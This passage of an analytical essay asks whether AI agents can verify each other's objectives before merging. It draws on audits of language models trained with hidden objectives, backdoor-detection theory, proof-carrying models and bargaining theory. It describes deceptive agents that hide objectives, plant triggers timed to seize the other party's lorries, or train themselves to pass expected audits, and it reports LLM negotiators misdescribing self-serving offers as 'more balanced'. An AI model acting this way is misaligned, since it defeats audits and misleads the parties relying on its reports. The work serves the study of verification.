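In the earlier example with 90% honest counterparts, a checking agent that stood to lose 100 times its possible gain could tolerate missing at most 7.1% of deceivers. The best set-up in AuditBench missed 42%. Even on the easiest group of models, it missed 13.4%, nearly twice the limit. If the possible loss were only ten times the gain, the limit would be 71%, and most of the set-ups would meet it. Audits of this quality might therefore be good enough for a merger in which neither side stakes much.

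That comparison assumes that the audit wrongly rejects only 10% of honest counterparts, but AuditBench doesn't report this rate. All 56 of its models were hiding something, and the investigator had to submit ten guesses in every run, so it would also submit ten guesses about an honest model. A checking agent that refused to merge whenever one of the guesses was alarming might never merge with anyone. It would need a second stage to test each guess, and nobody has measured how many honest models would fail that stage.

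Cost is not the main obstacle. At $10 per million tokens, the 25,000 tokens the investigator writes in one run would cost 25 cents. Running the target and reading the tools' output adds to this, but even if the total were a hundred times higher, a run would cost $25, compared with the $2 million that the merger in the earlier example would save.

Since runs are cheap, the agent could repeat them, but the misses are not independent, because the investigator finds some behaviours nearly every time and others hardly ever. With ordinary chat, it found the scepticism about AI rules in one run out of 16. At that rate, four runs would all miss it 77% of the time, and 16 runs would all miss it 36% of the time. The results with Petri suggest that using several different tools helps more, but no tool added much on the hardest group.

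Proving that an audit is good enough would also take a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 7.1% of deceivers, someone would have to test it on 41 independent cases without a failure. If the possible loss is 1,000 times the gain, the limit is 0.71% and the test would need about 420 cases. The 56 models in AuditBench may not count as 56 independent cases, because they share 14 behaviours. If each behaviour counts as one case, a perfect score would show with 95% confidence only that the audit misses fewer than about 19% of deceivers.

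A real audit before a merger would differ from these experiments, and some of the differences would help the checking agent. It could spend thousands of times as much on each target and use a much stronger investigator. It also wouldn't have to name the hidden objective exactly. If the furniture maker's agent says that it cares about fuel costs, solid evidence that it cares about something else is reason enough to stop, even if the importer's agent never learns what.

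The task is also harder for a checking agent because, unlike the investigator in AuditBench, it doesn't know whether there is anything to find. It may stop after a clean search with no way of knowing whether it missed something. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that brief, narrow training like theirs changes a small and fairly readable part of the network. Objectives that emerged gradually throughout training may be spread more widely and be harder to spot. Comparing a model with the version it was trained from can reveal recent changes, but only if the checking agent has that version.

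The teams that succeeded in 2025 also had the training data, which a rival might not share. Sheshadri and colleagues could use sparse autoencoders that another company had already built for Llama, with descriptions of the features. The importer's agent would have to build its own autoencoders for an unfamiliar network and then work out what the features meant. The counterpart might also have trained itself to pass the audits it expected.

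## What inspecting the weights cannot guarantee

The audits in AuditBench missed too many hidden behaviours for a high-stakes merger, but a better investigator might miss fewer. Three other doubts about inspection, which people often treat as one, would apply to any investigator. An agent's behaviour may fit more than one objective, working out everything a network could do may take too much computation, and a deceiver may have deliberately hidden something in the network.

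### One set of choices, several objectives

Suppose the importer's agent watches the furniture maker's agent choose between a motorway and a valley road. The furniture maker's agent always takes the valley road, which uses less fuel. It probably aims to save fuel and is good at choosing. But an agent that aimed to burn fuel and always picked the worst option for its own goal would make the same choice. So would an agent with no goal that took the valley road out of habit.

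| Goal | How the agent chooses | Road it takes | What a competent successor would do with this goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save fuel | Picks the best option | Valley road | Save fuel |
| Burn fuel | Picks the worst option | Valley road | Burn as much fuel as possible |
| None | Follows a fixed habit | Valley road | Treat all routes as equally good |

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. The paper uses "planner" to mean the rule that turns a goal into choices. Any goal fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner, because a planner can ignore the goal and produce the observed choices. Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

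Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour may not identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the goal and the planner. Reversing both takes only two minus signs, so "wants to burn fuel and chooses badly" is almost as short as "wants to save fuel and chooses well". The measure depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent one that favours the right answer, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no reasonable language would.

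An agent could perfectly predict every choice its counterpart would make without knowing the counterpart's goal. Prediction is not enough for a merger, because a merger transfers the goal from the old planner to a new one. If the parties pick the wrong row of the table, even a competent successor will pursue the wrong goal.

The theorem covers only behaviour, and weights are additional evidence. If the importer's agent found a part of the network that compared fuel costs and selected the lowest, it would have reason to prefer the first row. But it would still have to make an assumption about which internal calculations count as a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and note that people must share some, since they often agree about each other's motives.

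Once an auditor has made such an assumption, evidence can narrow the candidate objectives. Bou, Patel and colleagues tested this in *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) on seven models with 70 million to 8 billion weights. They trained each model to avoid toxic language, using an automatic classifier as the grader, so they knew the objective they were trying to recover. They then collected pairs of short replies to the same prompts, one from before this training and one from after.

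Each candidate objective was a list of numbers, θ, that said how much each feature of a text counts. The probability that the trained model's reply is the preferred one was

σ(αθ · Δφ)

where Δφ is the difference between the two replies' features, α is a fixed number for how consistently the model follows its objective, and σ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Bou and colleagues began with a wide spread of possible values for θ and updated it in five rounds, each with new pairs.

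The spread of candidate objectives shrank with each round. On a Llama model with a billion weights, a logarithmic measure of the room left for other candidates was −897 after five rounds, compared with −196 for a single round. But the inferred objective picked out the trained model's reply slightly less often, 75.2% of the time compared with 76.0%. The extra rounds did help when the researchers used the inferred objective to train the original model, which was a harder test. With the single-round objective, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". It wrote fluent replies when the objective came from later rounds, and toxicity fell about as much as in training with the real classifier.

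If α and θ both change sign, every probability in the formula stays the same. The pairs therefore can't rule out a model that likes toxic language but tends to choose against its preferences. Only the choice of a positive α rules it out. The method also covers only weighted sums of fixed features, so it could assign a very high probability to the best of these even when the true objective isn't among them.

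### What computation rules out

Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computing, shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. "Never cheats its partner" looks like such a property. If so, no procedure can check it correctly for every possible agent, though the theorem doesn't rule out checking it for a particular one.

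But Rice's theorem is about programs with unlimited memory, which may run forever. A network that reads a prompt of limited length and produces one token has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle a checker could try them all. With 100,000 possible tokens and prompts of 1,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts, so nobody could do this in practice, but the obstacle is the amount of computation, not Rice's theorem. An agent that keeps notes and runs for years is closer to the programs in the theorem, but its memory is finite too. The theorem also allows a procedure that gives correct answers about many programs and "don't know" about the rest.

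Many networks consist of units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. If a checker knows which units output zero, the rest of the calculation is simple arithmetic. But if each of 300 units may or may not output zero, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Verification programs avoid most of this work by calculating the range of values each unit can take and splitting the problem into cases only where the ranges are too wide to settle the question. They can still fail if this leaves too many cases to check.

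In the worst case, the number of possibilities to check still grows very quickly. Units of this kind can imitate the logical operations AND, OR and NOT, so an engineer can build a network that outputs 1 exactly when its input solves a given logic puzzle. Proving that the network never outputs 1 then means proving that the puzzle has no solution. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every such puzzle, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

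Networks trained to do useful work aren't necessarily worst cases, so it also matters what verifiers can handle in practice. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual contest for these programs. The networks ranged from one with about 100 parameters to an image classifier with 138 million. Researchers proposed them as challenges, so some may have been too large for the verifiers. One benchmark used transformers, the type of network behind language models. Its designers limited them to between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters to keep verification feasible. The Llama model in AuditBench has more than 900,000 times as many parameters.

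The contest also tests narrow properties. In the transformer benchmark, the verifier had to show that a picture's label stays the same when no colour value changes by more than 1/255 of its range. That property is easy to write as a formula. To check that an agent "keeps to the agreed compromise", even a verifier that could handle a network of any size would need a formula for that property, and nobody has one.

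The scoring rules would suit a cautious checking agent. A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150.

### Behaviour hidden on purpose

A deceiver could also plant a trigger, an input that makes the network behave differently from usual. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when a defender can notice this. Their work at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, uses a game with four steps:

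1. An attacker chooses an ordinary function that answers yes or no, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance selects one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker makes an altered function that gives the opposite answer on the trigger, but differs from the original on at most a small share ε of inputs.
4. The defender gets either the original function with a random input, or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

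The defender can read the whole function it receives. If it has unlimited computing time, its chance of being wrong is roughly *d* × ε, up to a constant factor, and never needs to exceed one half because it can always guess. Here ε is the fraction of inputs that the alteration affects, and *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how varied the possible functions are. It is the largest number of inputs to which these functions can give every possible combination of answers. With *d* = 1,000 and an alteration that affects one input in a million, the defender would be wrong in roughly 0.1% of games.

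Rarer triggers are therefore easier to detect in this game, which seems backwards. The altered function matches a normal function almost everywhere but departs from it at one point. To detect this, the defender can collect examples of the function's answers, use them to predict what a normal function would answer on the suspicious input, and repeat this with fresh examples. If most of the predictions disagree with the actual answer, the defender raises the alarm. Rare alterations seldom get into the examples and spoil the predictions.

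In general this takes far too long to run, but there are fast versions for functions that a computer can quickly learn from examples. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, allow an even faster defence, in which the defender only has to count the questions used to reach an answer. A branch that ends after three questions covers an eighth of all inputs, so a rare trigger almost always sits at the end of a very long branch. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random input has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching an endpoint 30 or more questions down.

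Large neural networks are much more varied than decision trees. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, sufficiently complex programs can contain planted behaviour that no efficient test can detect.

A merger is harder for the defender than the game in some ways. The trigger in the game is random, and Christiano and colleagues point out that hiding a trigger would be too easy if the attacker could choose it. The furniture maker's agent could choose its trigger, and might pick the moment when it gains control of the importer's lorries. The defender in the game also sees the suspicious input before deciding, whereas the importer's agent must decide before any such input has appeared. The importer's agent could gain the same advantage by using a monitor that examines each order and can block it before the lorries move.

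Christiano and colleagues focus mainly on AI systems that become deceptive during training without anyone intending it. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic concealment, though it might well produce networks that are hard to read in a looser sense. They also suggest that a defender with access to the entire training process may have enough information to find the trigger anyway. But a counterpart that hides something deliberately isn't limited to what ordinary training produces, and it can refuse to share its training records.

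### Letting the counterpart supply the proof

These results rule out methods that work on every network, but they don't show that a particular counterpart is impossible to check. The importer's agent doesn't need a universal method, because it can merge only with counterparts it can verify, much as DUPOC defects unless it finds a proof. Under this policy, a deceiver gains nothing from being unreadable, and an honest counterpart has a reason to make itself easy to check.

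If the proof covers everything that matters, this policy stops every deceiver, but it also wrongly rejects every honest counterpart that has no proof. In the earlier example, 90% of counterparts are honest and a check costs a tenth of the gain. If only one in nine honest counterparts could supply a proof, the agent would break even, since 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1. This would hold even for an agent that risked 1,000 times its gain, because the possible loss is no longer part of the calculation.

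In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to find the largest number that divides two given whole numbers, and to prove its answer to a simple checking program. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair −1 and 3. The program confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must therefore also divide 6, so it can't be larger than 6.

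The 6.3-million-parameter model proved 60.3% of its answers when trained on finished proofs alone. When the training examples also included intermediate steps of the calculation, it proved 96.0% of its answers, and 98.6% were correct. The program rejects every wrong answer, whatever proof comes with it, so its miss rate is zero. It also rejected the 2.6% of answers that were correct but lacked a valid proof.

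These guarantees cover one answer at a time and require a definition of a correct answer. The theory applies to a wide range of problems, including any yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory. "Does this agent care about fuel costs?" isn't yet a question of that kind. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) objects that self-proving models depend on checking programs that people write by hand for each task, and considers trained checkers instead. It also notes that a related method, building proofs from an analysis of a network's internals, gives stronger guarantees but doesn't yet scale to the models studied in the paper.

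A counterpart could also choose a design that makes it possible to prove things about its own network. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes small trained components for language models. These components answer questions about two people by following a chain of statements, as in a family tree. Each of the 23 components that learned the task has a proof that it answers correctly for chains of any length, if the statements don't form a loop. The proof checker Lean has confirmed nine of these proofs.

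The same checks rejected a component that was right in all 3,000 random tests when it could run until it settled. Its answer is due before then, and at that point it was wrong for chains of four or more statements. The proofs assume that the component receives the right input, but the researchers could only measure how well the language model reads the text, not prove it.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes extending this approach to the most powerful AI systems. Each program would carry a proof that it meets a written specification, and the hardware would run only programs with such a proof. The proposal relies on the fact that a proof can be very hard to find and still be easy to check. One widely used proof checker is about 300 lines of code. The party that writes the proof doesn't have to be trustworthy, because no amount of intelligence can produce a valid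 proof of something false.

They concede that the programs would generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they call "far too messy" for this. Instead, AI would discover useful methods, turn them into ordinary code and prove that the code meets the specification. In 2023 they thought the really hard steps were writing the code and finding the proof. AI has since become much better at both, so the specification is now the larger difficulty for a merger. The two agents would have to write down what their successor must do in circumstances neither has thought of.

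*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought that nobody could prove in advance that an advanced AI would stay close to its original goal, except for a hypothetical design that would need an impossible amount of computation. He offered no proof of this. He also warned that a proof about a real machine rests on our current understanding of physics, which may change. A more immediate worry is that the proof rests on assumptions about the hardware. Attackers have extracted signing keys from Intel processors without needing to find a fault in any program running on them.

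An honest counterpart might also refuse to replace its network with code simple enough to prove things about. The furniture maker's agent, for example, could lose the planning skill that made it worth merging with. Tegmark and Omohundro allow for a compromise, in which a network that nobody understands proposes actions and must prove that each one is safe. A successor could similarly use a small verified program to block any plan that gives furniture deliveries less than 40% of the lorry hours. That would guarantee the furniture maker its share, but the network could still fill that share with hours when the roads are jammed.

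## Why a counterpart might misstate its objectives

The deceivers in earlier sections wanted to take everything the importer's agent handed over. But a counterpart that intends to complete the merger may also lie about its objectives, because the two agents divide the gains according to what each claims to want.

### Lying for a larger share

If merging the two fleets would save a total of $3 million, the agents have to agree on how to split it. One well-known rule for this is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950. For each possible agreement, the rule uses each side's own utility function to calculate how much better off that side would be than with no deal. It then multiplies the two gains and selects the agreement with the largest product (Kıbrıs, 2008, *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*).

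Nash proved that his bargaining solution is the only rule that meets four conditions. It never picks an agreement if another would help one side without hurting the other. It treats sides in identical positions the same way. Changing the units of the utility numbers doesn't change its choice, and neither does removing an option it hadn't chosen.

Because the units of utility don't affect the split, an agent can't gain a larger share by multiplying all its utilities by the same factor, as it could with a weighted sum.

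An agent can still gain by lying about its attitude to risk. Let *x* be the furniture maker's share of the savings. Its agent has the utility function *x*ᵃ, and the importer's agent has (1 − *x*)ᵇ. An agent with an exponent of 1 values every extra dollar equally, but with an exponent below 1 it values each extra dollar less than the one before, so it dislikes risk. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, it values a guaranteed quarter of the savings as much as a coin toss for all of them.

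If both agents get nothing without a deal, Nash's rule picks the *x* that maximises *x*ᵃ(1 − *x*)ᵇ. The product is largest where *a*/*x* = *b*/(1 − *x*), which gives

*x* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, the furniture maker gets a third of the savings, or $1 million. If its agent claims that *a* is 1, the maker gets half, or $1.5 million. Kıbrıs gives an example with the same shares, in which a country joining the European Union negotiates the tariff it may charge. The tariff falls from 1/2 to 1/3 if the country becomes more averse to risk, because it has more to fear from a breakdown in the talks.

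The importer's agent would find it hard to catch this lie. An agent with *a* = 0.5 and one with *a* = 1 both want as much money as possible. They make the same choices when no risk is involved and differ only in which gambles they accept.

Crawford and Varian showed in 1979 that both sides have a reason to exaggerate, whatever the other side does, because a higher exponent *a* in the formula always means a larger share. If the rules exclude claims of enjoying risk, the highest exponent an agent can claim is 1, so both agents claim 1 and split the savings equally, whatever their real preferences. This can leave a liar worse off than if both had been honest. Suppose the true exponents are 0.5 for the furniture maker's agent and 0.25 for the importer's. If both were honest, the furniture maker would get two-thirds. But if its agent told the truth while the importer's claimed 1, it would get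 only a third, so its agent also claims 1 and gets half.

The agents lose no money in this game, because they still share the whole $3 million. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) extended the game to several goods. For a large class of bargaining rules, there are equilibria in which both sides claim an exponent of 1 for every good. The outcome is then roughly what they would get by splitting every good equally and trading at market prices.

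In a merger, unlike in these games, a false report can also harm the agent that made it, because the successor acts on the objectives that the agents reported. If the furniture maker's agent had claimed *a* = 1, a successor acting for it would choose a 50% chance of all the savings over a guaranteed 40% of them. The guaranteed amount is worth 0.63 under the agent's true utility function, while the gamble is worth 0.5. The more the successor relies on the reported objective in later decisions, the more a false report harms the agent that made it.

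### What private information costs in total

Lies can also prevent worthwhile deals. Suppose the importer's agent wants the furniture maker's depot, which is worth *v* to the importer and *c* to the furniture maker. Each agent knows only its own figure, and each figure is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $1 million. The deal is worth making whenever *v* is larger than *c*. If the agents made every such deal, their combined gain would average about $167,000, counting the times when there is no deal to make.

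Suppose each agent names a price in secret, and they trade at the midpoint if the offer is at least as high as the asking price. The importer's agent has a reason to offer less than *v*, and the furniture maker's agent has a reason to ask for more than *c*. In the best-known equilibrium, in millions of dollars, their prices are:

- offer = 2*v*/3 + 1/12
- asking price = 2*c*/3 + 1/4

If the depot is worth $600,000 to the importer and $400,000 to the furniture maker, the offer is about $483,000 and the asking price about $517,000, so they don't trade and they miss out on a gain of $200,000. Under these rules, a deal happens only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least $250,000. The average gain falls to 9/64 of a million dollars, or about $141,000, which is 84% of the maximum.

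Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary arrangement does better in this example without outside money. Their theorem covers any case in which the two private values are independent and their possible ranges overlap. No rule can then meet all of these requirements:

1. The sides make every worthwhile deal and no others.
2. Each side does best by reporting its value honestly.
3. Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
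4. No outsider has to put in money.

Suppose the last requirement is dropped. The importer pays whatever the furniture maker's agent says the depot is worth to the furniture maker, and the furniture maker receives whatever the importer's agent says it is worth to the importer. Each agent's report then affects whether the deal happens but not its own price, so honesty is best. But the furniture maker receives more than the importer pays, and somebody has to cover the difference. In the example, this subsidy averages $167,000, as much as the deals themselves gain. The theorem implies that no other rule could secure every worthwhile deal with a smaller subsidy.

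Private information blocks many deals, but mostly those with small gains. In the example, only nine in sixteen worthwhile deals go through, but they provide 84% of the possible gains. The loss disappears if both sides know that a deal is worthwhile. If they know the depot is worth at least $500,000 to the importer and at most $400,000 to the furniture maker, they can agree on a fixed price of $450,000 without learning anything more. Two fleets that would clearly both gain from merging could similarly do so on simple terms. The 84% figure isn't an estimate for mergers, because it comes from a deal over a single depot and an objective covers far more than one number.

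Better rules may not be enough to make negotiators honest. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* reports that people keep shading their bids even when honesty is strictly the best strategy. An agent might do the same if its principal told it to haggle.

### Would rational agents find a way?

Members of an online forum debated the same problem for much more powerful agents. Alexey Turchin, who writes about catastrophic risks, pointed out that an agent might send its source code to prove its objectives, but any source code could be faked. He thought that the more advanced two agents are, the harder it is for them to prove their values to each other. He had once concluded that any two sufficiently advanced agents will go to war, a conclusion he described as too strong.

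Turchin was right that source code alone proves nothing about an agent's objectives, but two agents that can't verify each other need not go to war. They can still trade or leave each other alone.

Vladimir Slepnev replied that war wastes resources, so sufficiently rational agents would agree on a war's probable outcome and divide the resources accordingly. He thought even a friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser would merge at once. He didn't know how they would deal with forged messages, but he expected superintelligences to find a way.

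His argument shows that there is always some settlement both sides would prefer to a war, but not that they can find it and enforce it. The two agents bargaining over the depot are perfectly rational, yet they still miss seven of every sixteen worthwhile deals.

A third commenter cited a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon on why rational states fight. The commenter summarised Fearon's answer as two causes. States may have private information, such as their military strength, that they have reason to hide or misrepresent. They may also be unable to commit to a peace that both would prefer.

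In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) adapt an example of the first cause. Country 1 proposes to divide a territory with Country 2, and they fight if Country 2 refuses. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2 is strong or weak.

In this hypothetical example, a war can start without anyone miscalculating. Country 2 has an 80% chance of winning the territory if it is strong and a 20% chance if it is weak. Each side loses the equivalent of a tenth of the territory's value by fighting. A strong Country 2 therefore expects to gain 70% of the territory's value from a war, and a weak one expects to gain 10%. Country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that Country 2 is strong.

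If Country 1 offers 0.7, it always gets peace and keeps 0.3. If it offers 0.1, a weak Country 2 accepts and Country 1 keeps 0.9, but a strong Country 2 fights and Country 1 can expect 0.1. The chance that Country 2 is weak is 0.8, so the low offer is worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 on average. Country 1 therefore makes the low offer, despite a one-in-five chance of war.

Slepnev suggested that agents in this position could agree on a test, such as a simulated war, and commit to accepting its result. An agent with a secret advantage could reveal it in return for a promise of a larger share. The third commenter suspected that agents with too little information to avoid a war might also have too little to agree on such a test, and wanted to see a proper model. Another participant pointed out that, to prove its promise is binding, an agent might have to reveal its successor's source code,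 including any secrets in it. The two agents would then practically have to merge before they could start bargaining. Slepnev agreed that bargaining between AIs is a very hard problem that people know almost nothing about.

Fearon's two causes can prevent rational agents from reaching a deal, but agents that could verify and commit well enough would avoid both. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* adds that incompatible commitments could still prevent a deal. For example, if two agents have each already bound themselves to accept no less than 60% of the gains, they can't make a deal even if they understand each other perfectly.

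### Why an honest agent may refuse inspection

One argument suggests that honest agents would volunteer for inspection. Suppose fleets vary in quality and each owner can prove how good its fleet is. Buyers assume that a fleet without proof is of average quality, so the owners of the best fleets supply proof. This lowers the average quality of the fleets without proof, so the owners of the best remaining fleets supply it too, and so on until only the owners of the worst fleets have nothing to gain from it. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for objectives, an agent that refused inspection would in effect be admitting that it had something to hide.

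Unravelling can fail if the proof also reveals something else. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 would gain from a surprise attack on the right place but would lose more by attacking the wrong one, so it doesn't attack while it has to guess. Inspectors who came to measure Country 2's army would also find the weak point. If the inspection showed that Country 2 was strong, Country 1 would offer it 0.7, which is what it already expected from a war. A strong Country 2 would therefore gain nothing from the inspection and would expose its weak point, so it refuses.

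The offer of 0.7 reflects a more general problem. A party that learns how little the other side would accept can offer exactly that and keep the rest. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that in situations like this, someone who can prove private information can end up worse off, in some equilibria, than someone who cannot.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states rarely agree to limit their weapons mainly because inspection can endanger the inspected state. In their model, one state can arm in secret and the other can monitor it. Monitoring must be thorough enough to deter cheating, but it must reveal little enough that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than use what it has learned to attack. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than is safe, no agreement is possible.

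If inspectors learned only whether the other side was cheating, some level of monitoring would always work in this model, however great the temptation to cheat. So a strong motive to lie doesn't by itself prevent an agreement. The obstacle is the other information inspectors learn.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the invasion in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain also resisted inspections, fearing they would expose military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered large warships, which other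 states could count by spying.

According to Coe and Vaynman, the problem is worst when a state keeps other secrets in the places inspectors need to see. Inspectors might need to visit a few large plants to check a ban on producing nuclear material, but many military bases to check a ban on turning existing material into weapons.

By this standard, a neural network is close to the worst case. Its objectives, skills and any secrets it learned in training are all stored in the same weights, and nobody knows how to hand over only the part that shows its objectives. If the importer's agent received a copy of the furniture maker's agent, it could run thousands of practice negotiations to find the lowest share the copy would accept. It could also look for messages that trick the copy into bad deals, then send them to the original. War on the Rocks, a defence and security publication, applies Coe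 and Vaynman's argument to agreements between states about AI. It adds that states have less reason for restraint in a race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly than they had in some arms races.

A refusal to be inspected is weak evidence of dishonesty, because honest counterparts may refuse to protect their secrets. Suppose 90% of counterparts are honest, and all the deceivers and half of the honest ones refuse inspection. About 82% of those that refuse are then honest. But an agent that risks losing 100 times its possible gain would need to be more than 99% sure before merging without a check. It therefore has to turn away every counterpart that refuses, and it loses half of the good mergers.

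### Revealing only what the deal needs

According to a forum member's summary of his debate with Yudkowsky, the hacker George Hotz argued that AIs have an incentive to lie to each other, and that sharing source code doesn't help because it creates security risks and the code may be false.

Vladimir Nesov replied on the forum that the agents never need to show each other their code. Each could write a separate negotiating program and submit it to a shared arena. The programs would read each other and reach a verdict, and the arena would reveal only the verdict. Each agent would have a reason to submit a program that is easy to understand and faithfully pursues its interests, even if the agent itself remained unreadable.

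Nesov's critic answered that each AI would send a negotiator that didn't know its maker's true goals, use it to win as much as possible, and break the deal later. Nesov said he was assuming both sides would respect the verdict, and that whether they would was a separate question.

His proposal protects an honest agent's secrets, so it answers half of Hotz's objection. But it doesn't make agents more truthful about their objectives, because the negotiating program is a report of what its maker wants. The furniture maker's agent could write a fully readable negotiator with *a* = 1 instead of 0.5 and collect its extra $500,000. The importer's agent would still need other evidence to know whether the program's objectives matched its maker's.

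DiGiovanni and Clifton formalized the promise Slepnev had in mind. An agent reveals its private information only to a counterpart that has committed to a particular agreement and to revealing its own information in return. If the counterpart has made any other commitment, the agent reveals nothing and punishes it.

In the war example, Country 1 could commit to giving Country 2 a share of 0.75 if inspectors find it strong and 0.1 if they find it weak, and to leaving the weak point alone either way. A strong Country 2 then gets 0.75 instead of the 0.7 it expects from a war, and a weak one gets the same as before. Country 1's average rises from 0.74 to 0.77 because it no longer fights.

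DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such commitments make efficient outcomes possible in general, meaning outcomes that can't be improved for one player without hurting another. Any payoffs the game can produce can be an equilibrium if each player expects at least what it could secure if the others punished it and withheld their information. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that private values stay private unless someone chooses to report them, whereas these agents can prove their values and can't present false ones.

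The simplest version requires the agents' commitments to match exactly, as Tennenholtz's programs do. DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe a program that instead simulates the other side to see whether it will disclose and cooperate. To keep the simulations from going on forever, the program sometimes cooperates without finishing them, with a small probability ε at each step. A deviator can exploit this, but it gains at most

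*u*((1 − ε)⁻² − 1)

where *u* is the highest payoff that any player can get. With ε = 0.01, the limit is about 2% of *u*. That sounds small, but in the trust game with a gain of 1 and a loss of 100, a betrayer can get 102, and 2% of that is twice what it would earn honestly. With ε = 0.001, the limit falls to about a fifth of the honest gain, but the simulations run longer.

Using such a program creates a new risk, because a counterpart that reads an agent's code may find the agent's private information before disclosing anything itself. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for strategy separate from the private information. Another option they suggest is a secure box, in which copies of both agents read each other in full but can't act on the outside world. The copies report only what the agents have agreed to disclose, and if a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes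 its contents.

A box like this would remove an honest agent's main reason to refuse inspection. But both sides would have to trust the hardware, and the copies inside would have to understand each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that a neural network's commitments may be implicit in its weights, and that agents trained separately may be unable to read them. Like the investigator in AuditBench, a copy in the box could miss what its target was hiding and mistakenly report that the target was honest.

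*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also doubts that agents can practically reveal their models' source code, and warns that agents' commitments may be incompatible. Clifton notes that an agent might have to redesign itself to become readable, and could fall behind its rivals while doing so. Slightly better commitments could even make conflict worse, for example by encouraging agents to commit to carrying out threats. Some private facts may also be impossible to summarise. If the only way to learn how hard an agent would fight is to simulate it in thousands of situations, disclosing this could take a lot of computation.

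### What language models do with true information

In theory, two agents that know everything about each other's values should make every worthwhile deal. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do. The researchers ran ten models in three kinds of market, usually with copies of the same model on both sides, and told every agent to maximise its own gains. They supplied the facts about the other side themselves, so no agent had to judge whether these were true. The experiments therefore measure how honest disclosure affects a deal, which an honest agent needs to know before it agrees to inspection.

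In the trading market, two agents exchanged resources they valued differently. In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each named one price. The table compares agents that knew the exact values with agents that knew only a ranking, which was the partner's preferred resource in the market and the order of buyers' values and sellers' costs in the auction.

| Market and model | Share of possible gains, rankings only | Share of possible gains, exact values |
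|---|---|---|
| Trade in two resources, GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade in two resources, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Trade in ten resources, GPT-5.1 | 63.8% | 80.4% |
| Auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction, Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

In the auctions, knowing each other's exact values led sellers to ask for more and most models' buyers to offer less, so they missed trades that would have benefited both. With nothing hidden, Claude Opus 5.5 lost 36% of the possible gains. That is more than twice the 16% lost to private information in the depot example, though the markets differ.

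In the trading market, exact values helped agents find better exchanges but also let them see how much they could take. Erdogan and colleagues counted counteroffers that raised the proposer's own gain while lowering the total. In markets where the second agent had more opportunity to make them, GPT-6 Sol's average rose from 0.63 to 1.5 such counteroffers per negotiation. The second agent gained 11 percentage points of the maximum total, and the first lost 22.5. With ten resources, good exchanges were harder to find, and exact values raised total gains for nine of the ten models.

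In a third market, one buyer and one seller haggled over a price in up to six messages. Grok 4.7's agents reached agreement 80% of the time when they knew only whether a profitable deal existed, and every time when they knew each other's exact values. But the agreements became much less equal. On a scale where 1 is an even split, their average score fell from 0.89 (about 67–33) to 0.17 (about 96–4), and the agent that made the first offer usually got the larger share. Claude Opus 5.5 divided the gains almost evenly with the same information, so an agent deciding whether to reveal its values would benefit from knowing which model it was dealing with.

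The models also misdescribed their own offers. In one negotiation, GPT-5.1 made a counteroffer that raised its own share from 26.7% to 93.3% and called it "more balanced". The other agent objected and got a fairer deal.

Erdogan and colleagues also tried giving the exact values to a mediator, which proposed the exchange with the largest total gain that both agents would accept. This came close to the maximum in the same markets where agents negotiating directly had done better when they had less information. Merging agents might also do better if they showed their objectives to a mediator they both trust but not to each other.

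## Building a new agent together instead of inspecting the old one

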